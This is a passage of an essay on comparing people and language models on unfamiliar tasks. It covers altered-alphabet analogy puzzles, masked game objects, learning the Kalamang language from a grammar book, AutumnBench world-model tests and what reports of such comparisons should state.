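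GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, although nobody had told it to use code for counting. When the experimenters told this version not to run code, its score fell to 22.5%. GPT-4 also did better when it was allowed to reason in words, but still not as well as people.

In the preprint of the reply (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles, or 58%. In ten of the puzzles, the solver had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. GPT-4 got nine of these wrong because it assumed a step of one letter without using code to check. It used code to check the tenth and got it right.

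Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require positions. They say a solver only needs to understand which letter comes next and which comes before in the new alphabet. In their tests, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time where the order had changed. They also note that code helped less with two types of puzzle, sorting letters and replacing one that is out of place. The preprint's figures support this, since these two types account for 34 of the 50 errors. In 22 of those 34, however, GPT-4 followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example, and people often make this kind of error too.

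The counting objection is strong for Hodel and West's two-letter steps but weaker for Lewis and Mitchell's easiest puzzles, which use one-letter steps that GPT-4 could manage on their own. Still, a solver who can take a step when asked may fail to do it while also looking for a rule. When GPT-4 used code, its correct answers typically came with an accurate explanation of the rule, so it could evidently find many of the analogies. The drop in its score shows that it depended on the familiar alphabet, but not that it was unable to see analogies.

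Researchers can separate the two by testing the extra skill by itself. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* with 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four language models. The table shows the percentage of letter puzzles they solved in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols such as * and @.

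| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children's results make this comparison much more convincing. They started well below GPT-4o and still did no worse with symbols, which suggests that the adults didn't hold steady only because the puzzles were easy for them. When asked to find the next and previous letters, Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, so difficulty with that step can't explain its 22-point drop on the analogies.

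The order of the puzzles is a weakness. People began with the Latin alphabet and then worked through the same rules in the same order in the other two alphabets, so practice could have made up for any difficulty with the unfamiliar symbols. The models could also see their earlier answers, but may have learned less from them. Starting half of the participants with the symbols would show how much practice contributed.

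The study appeared in April 2026, but its models date from 2024, and a limit of ten tokens per answer left them no room to reason in writing. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), a review from May, also relies on the results for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Counting, at least, is now less of an obstacle. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six newer models were right 80.3% of the time on a letter-counting task without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a lot of reasoning. Finding distances in a shuffled alphabet is a different task, but a model that counts this well would probably do much better on the altered puzzles than GPT-4 did.

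Two reasoning models did badly on another altered test. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, gave them text versions of the pattern puzzles used in intelligence tests. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% on the original puzzles to 17.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. But the altered puzzles were also longer, had a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the solver was seeing, so the drops are weak evidence about the effect of familiarity.

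### Masking the names of things

Dubey and colleagues redrew the objects in a platform game to hide what they were. Language models often receive games as text, so researchers can hide the objects by changing the words. If a model plays worse when a key is called something else, it was relying on what it already knew about the word "key".

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) describes such an experiment with formal definitions of 35 games. The models had to work out the state of a game several steps ahead. They did best with the original names, less well with random strings of characters, worse with placeholders such as "term1" and "term2", and worst with ordinary words whose meanings conflicted with the rules. In the platform game, misleading pictures similarly slowed people down more than plain blocks did.

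Placeholders and random strings both hide what a thing is, so the difference in scores between them cannot come from the loss of prior knowledge. The paper suggests that models mix up placeholders because they look alike. Masking can therefore lower a score for reasons unrelated to what it hides.

This side effect can decide the result. In *Lomekwi* (2026), models had to discover how to make and use tools whose names changed in every run. With pronounceable nonsense names such as "mifkand" and "varmkey", they solved 24 of 40 runs. With labels that were harder to keep track of, they solved none, because they made mistakes about what they were holding and tried to use objects that did not exist.

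The pronounceable names caused a different problem because they sounded like words from a fantasy game. They introduced new expectations in place of the ones that masking had removed, and one model invented a "rune-sphere" and a "wardbane" to go with them.

Words that psychologists made up long ago can also carry associations. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) disguised a potion-mixing game by calling the potions "daxes" and the ingredients "blickets". Both words would be meaningless to a child. But psychologists have long used "blicket" for blocks that start a machine, as in the experiments that Gopnik describes, and a language model's training data probably includes some of their papers.

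A mask can also change how a whole game is presented while keeping every possible line of play. For example, tic-tac-toe is equivalent to a game in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) uses reworded games of this kind to test whether models rely on remembered positions. It also counts how often a model's reasoning names the original game, since a model that recognizes the game can use what it remembers. This count is a minimum estimate of how often models recognize the game, because a model may do so without naming it.

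Most people find adding up numbers harder than looking for three in a row, so they would probably play the disguised game worse too. Without human scores, nobody can tell how much of a model's drop in performance comes from the extra arithmetic. *TextAtari* (2025) has the same problem. It compares ordinary text descriptions of Atari games with "Obscured" ones that leave only positions and numbers, but a person playing from a list of coordinates would be hindered by more than the missing object names.

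Researchers could address some of these problems by using several masks and testing both people and models on all of them. They could also check whether a player can keep track of the new labels, for instance by asking which objects the player is holding. If the player can't, a poor score is weak evidence about prior knowledge.

### Material that neither side knows

Researchers can also test with material that few people have met and that rarely appears in training data, instead of disguising something familiar. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, 2023) uses Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models received reference material written by linguists, and one person learned the language from the same material.

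Each translation received a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short sequences of letters it shared with a correct translation. The person scored 51.6 when translating into English and 57.0 into Kalamang. The best model results were 44.7 and 45.8. The person's lead was larger for Kalamang, perhaps because a model that writes fluent English can produce a plausible English sentence even when it can translate only part of the original.

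This design makes the language almost equally new to humans and models, but it doesn't control for skill at learning from a grammar book. A language model has probably been trained on many grammars, while most adults have never opened one written by a linguist. The human score also came from one person, who may have been much better at this than most people. The models in the comparison date from 2023.

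Publishing a test that uses rare material can make the material less rare, because it puts sentences and translations online, where developers may collect them for training. Researchers can avoid this by inventing a language shortly before the test, but they are likely to build it from nouns, verbs and other parts they know. The language can then have new words but a quite familiar structure, possibly more familiar to humans than to models, or the reverse.

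The unusual programming languages in Sharma and Chopra's study were hard as well as rare. Testing Python programmers with the same documentation and the same amount of time would have shown how hard the languages are for newcomers. The study could also have used an invented language as easy as Python but with different commands. If a model did much worse in that language than in Python, difficulty could not be the main reason.

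*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 121 two-player games, most of them never published before. More than 450 people and a range of models judged the games before playing them, for example by predicting how likely each player was to win. In the 78 games where the result of perfect play could be estimated, people's predictions came close to that result 69% of the time, GPT-4's 59% when it reasoned in writing, and GPT-5's 88%.

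GPT-5's predictions were closer to perfect play than those of OpenAI's earlier model o3, but less like people's. A researcher would prefer GPT-5 for finding the right answer and o3 for learning what a beginner would think. So even when a task is equally new to people and models, researchers still have to choose whether to compare the models with perfect play or with people.

The games are also all variants of tic-tac-toe. People and models both know tic-tac-toe well, which makes the comparison fairer but means that the games test only small departures from a familiar game. Collins and colleagues argue that the games are unlikely to be in the models' training data, but they did not measure how new the games were to the people or the models.

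### Testing what a player has learned

A player in a new game has to find out how the game works, guess the goal and carry out a plan. Failing at any of these may lead to the same low score, and a lucky player can win without understanding much.

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separate learning the rules from winning. Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds. The player first explores a world with no goal and no score, and can restart it at any time. When the player decides to move on, the test presents one of three tasks in a changed version of that world:

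- **Fill in what is hidden.** The player watches a sequence with parts covered up and has to work out what is behind the cover at the end.
- **Spot a change.** One of the rules changes, and the player has to report the first moment when something happens that the old rules would not have produced.
- **Make a plan.** The player has to bring the world into a given arrangement.

These tasks could be set in the tile game, where a player slides tiles sideways to match a colour. Memorizing a winning series of moves would not help someone say which tile was behind a cover. A player who understood that tiles only move sideways would notice at once if one moved up.

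AutumnBench has 129 problems, three for each world. Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five leading models of the time, and people did substantially better. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how people and models explored and how they revised their conclusions when something unexpected happened.

The result is good evidence that those models learned less about the worlds than people did, since a player could not score well just by finding the goal quickly. It does not show that the models drew worse conclusions from the same evidence, because each player decided what to try and when to stop, and a model that stopped too early would have had less evidence. Researchers could separate exploration from inference by showing people and models the same recording of someone else exploring, then giving them the same tasks.

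Prior experience still plays a part. People worked from a picture in a web browser and models from text, and knowing how objects usually behave helps with guessing what is behind a cover. The set of 43 worlds is fixed, and although the programming language they are written in makes it easy to add more, someone has to keep doing so. The comparison predates the large rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026, so current models may well do better.

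Another way to test what someone has learned is to ask them to explain it. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), the solver sees three examples of how a coloured grid changes, and must state the rule and apply it to a new grid. A correct grid with a wrong rule suggests that the solver used a shortcut. A wrong rule is weaker evidence of this in people, who can often do things they can't explain, as Day and Goldstone's students did. AutumnBench avoids this problem by judging only what players do.

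### Learning curves and questionnaires

A player's first score depends heavily on what the player already knew, so researchers can also measure how the score changes with practice. Ying and colleagues criticize tests that record how well a system performs but not how it adapts. GPT-4's score on base-9 addition more than doubled after 16 examples, so its first score alone would have greatly understated its ability to adapt.

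Learning curves don't completely remove the effect of prior experience. Suppose a person improves from 40% to 60% over five games, while a model improves from 10% to 55%. The model gained more, but it had more left to learn, and the first gains may have been the easiest. The comparison depends on the scale used to measure improvement, just as it does for drops in performance.

Tsividis and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their Atari study by comparing people and a program from the point where both had the same score. The two were still not in the same position, because the person may have reached that score within a minute and the program after many hours.

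Researchers also have to say what a model can carry over from one game to the next. If each game starts with an empty context window and the weights are fixed, the model won't improve from game to game, however well it learns within each one. If it keeps notes, its improvement also depends on how good they are. People keep their memories, so a person can be new to a game only once, while researchers can test fresh copies of a model repeatedly.

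The simplest way to learn about human participants' prior experience is a questionnaire. Participants can say how often they play games, which kinds they know and whether the new game reminded them of another. It is better to ask after they have played, because a question about Minecraft beforehand might give them a hint.

Asking participants about their prior experience can show how much a human baseline depends on who took part. If regular players finish 60% of the games in a test and other people finish 30%, a group in which 80% play regularly would average 54%, and a group in which 20% do would average 36%. A model that scored 45% would be below the first baseline and above the second.

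People don't always know which past experiences they are drawing on, so a questionnaire will miss some of them. A model's account of its training is even less reliable, because it may be unable to report what was in the data. Developers could search that data for similar tasks and publish what they find. When they don't, outsiders can only look for signs of prior exposure in the model's answers, such as Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour code.

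### What to report about both sides

A report that calls a task novel should state:

- **What is new:** the particular level, the rules or the whole type of task, and for whom.
- **What each side already knew:** people's experience with similar tasks, and what the developer did or did not train the model on. If nobody outside the company knows, the report should say so.
- **How the test makers chose the tasks:** how many they discarded, and whether they did so because of human or model scores.
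- **What each side received:** the format, instructions, examples, tools, time and number of attempts, and what a model could remember between attempts.
- **Who took part:** how researchers recruited people, how many gave up, and which version of the model they tested, with which harness and when.
- **All the scores:** results for people and models on both the familiar and the unfamiliar version, if there are two, and not only the difference between them.
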